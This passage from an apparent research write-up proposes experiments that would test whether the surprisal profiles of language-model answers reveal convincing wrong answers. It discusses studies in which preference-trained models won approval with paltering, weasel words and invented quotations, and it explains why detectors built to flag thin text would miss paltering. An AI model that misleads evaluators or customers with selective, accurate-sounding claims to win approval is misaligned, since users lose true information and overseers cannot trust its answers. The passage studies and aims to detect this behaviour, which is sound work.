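The last column matters most for information profiles. Empty rhetoric is the closest of the four to padding, and weasel words resemble the vague answers that reward models tend to score highly. Both might lower the information per token, but neither measurably worsened customers' choices. Paltering did the most harm, and because it can consist entirely of specific, accurate statements, a measure designed to detect thin or predictable text would probably miss it.

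### Connecting profiles to persuasion

The studies by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues recorded approval, accuracy, satisfaction and claims, but not information profiles. The studies of entropy recorded correctness, but not whether the reasoning persuaded anyone. Nobody has yet shown that convincing wrong answers have a different profile from correct ones.

Researchers could test this directly with the answers from these experiments. They could take answers that evaluators approved, both correct and wrong, match them for length and task, and measure each one's surprisal profile with a separate language model. They would also count and check the factual claims in each answer. Comparing approved answers with rejected ones would not be enough, because a profile might track persuasiveness but not truth. Including answers from both the SFT model and the PPO model would show whether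 preference training had changed the profiles.

For QuALITY, the outside reader would need both the full passage and the question. A real quotation should then have very low surprisal after its first few words, because the reader can predict the rest from the passage, while an invented quotation should continue to contain high-surprisal words. Without the passage, both kinds of quotation could have similar surprisal.

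A real quotation that supports the wrong conclusion would go undetected, because its surprisal would be low and a fact checker would mark it as accurate. Researchers would therefore also have to count the relevant facts that the answer left out. Liang and colleagues' shop suits this because each product has a list of eight attributes. Researchers could count how many attributes an assistant reported correctly, invented or omitted, and then test whether the surprisal profile predicts any of those counts.
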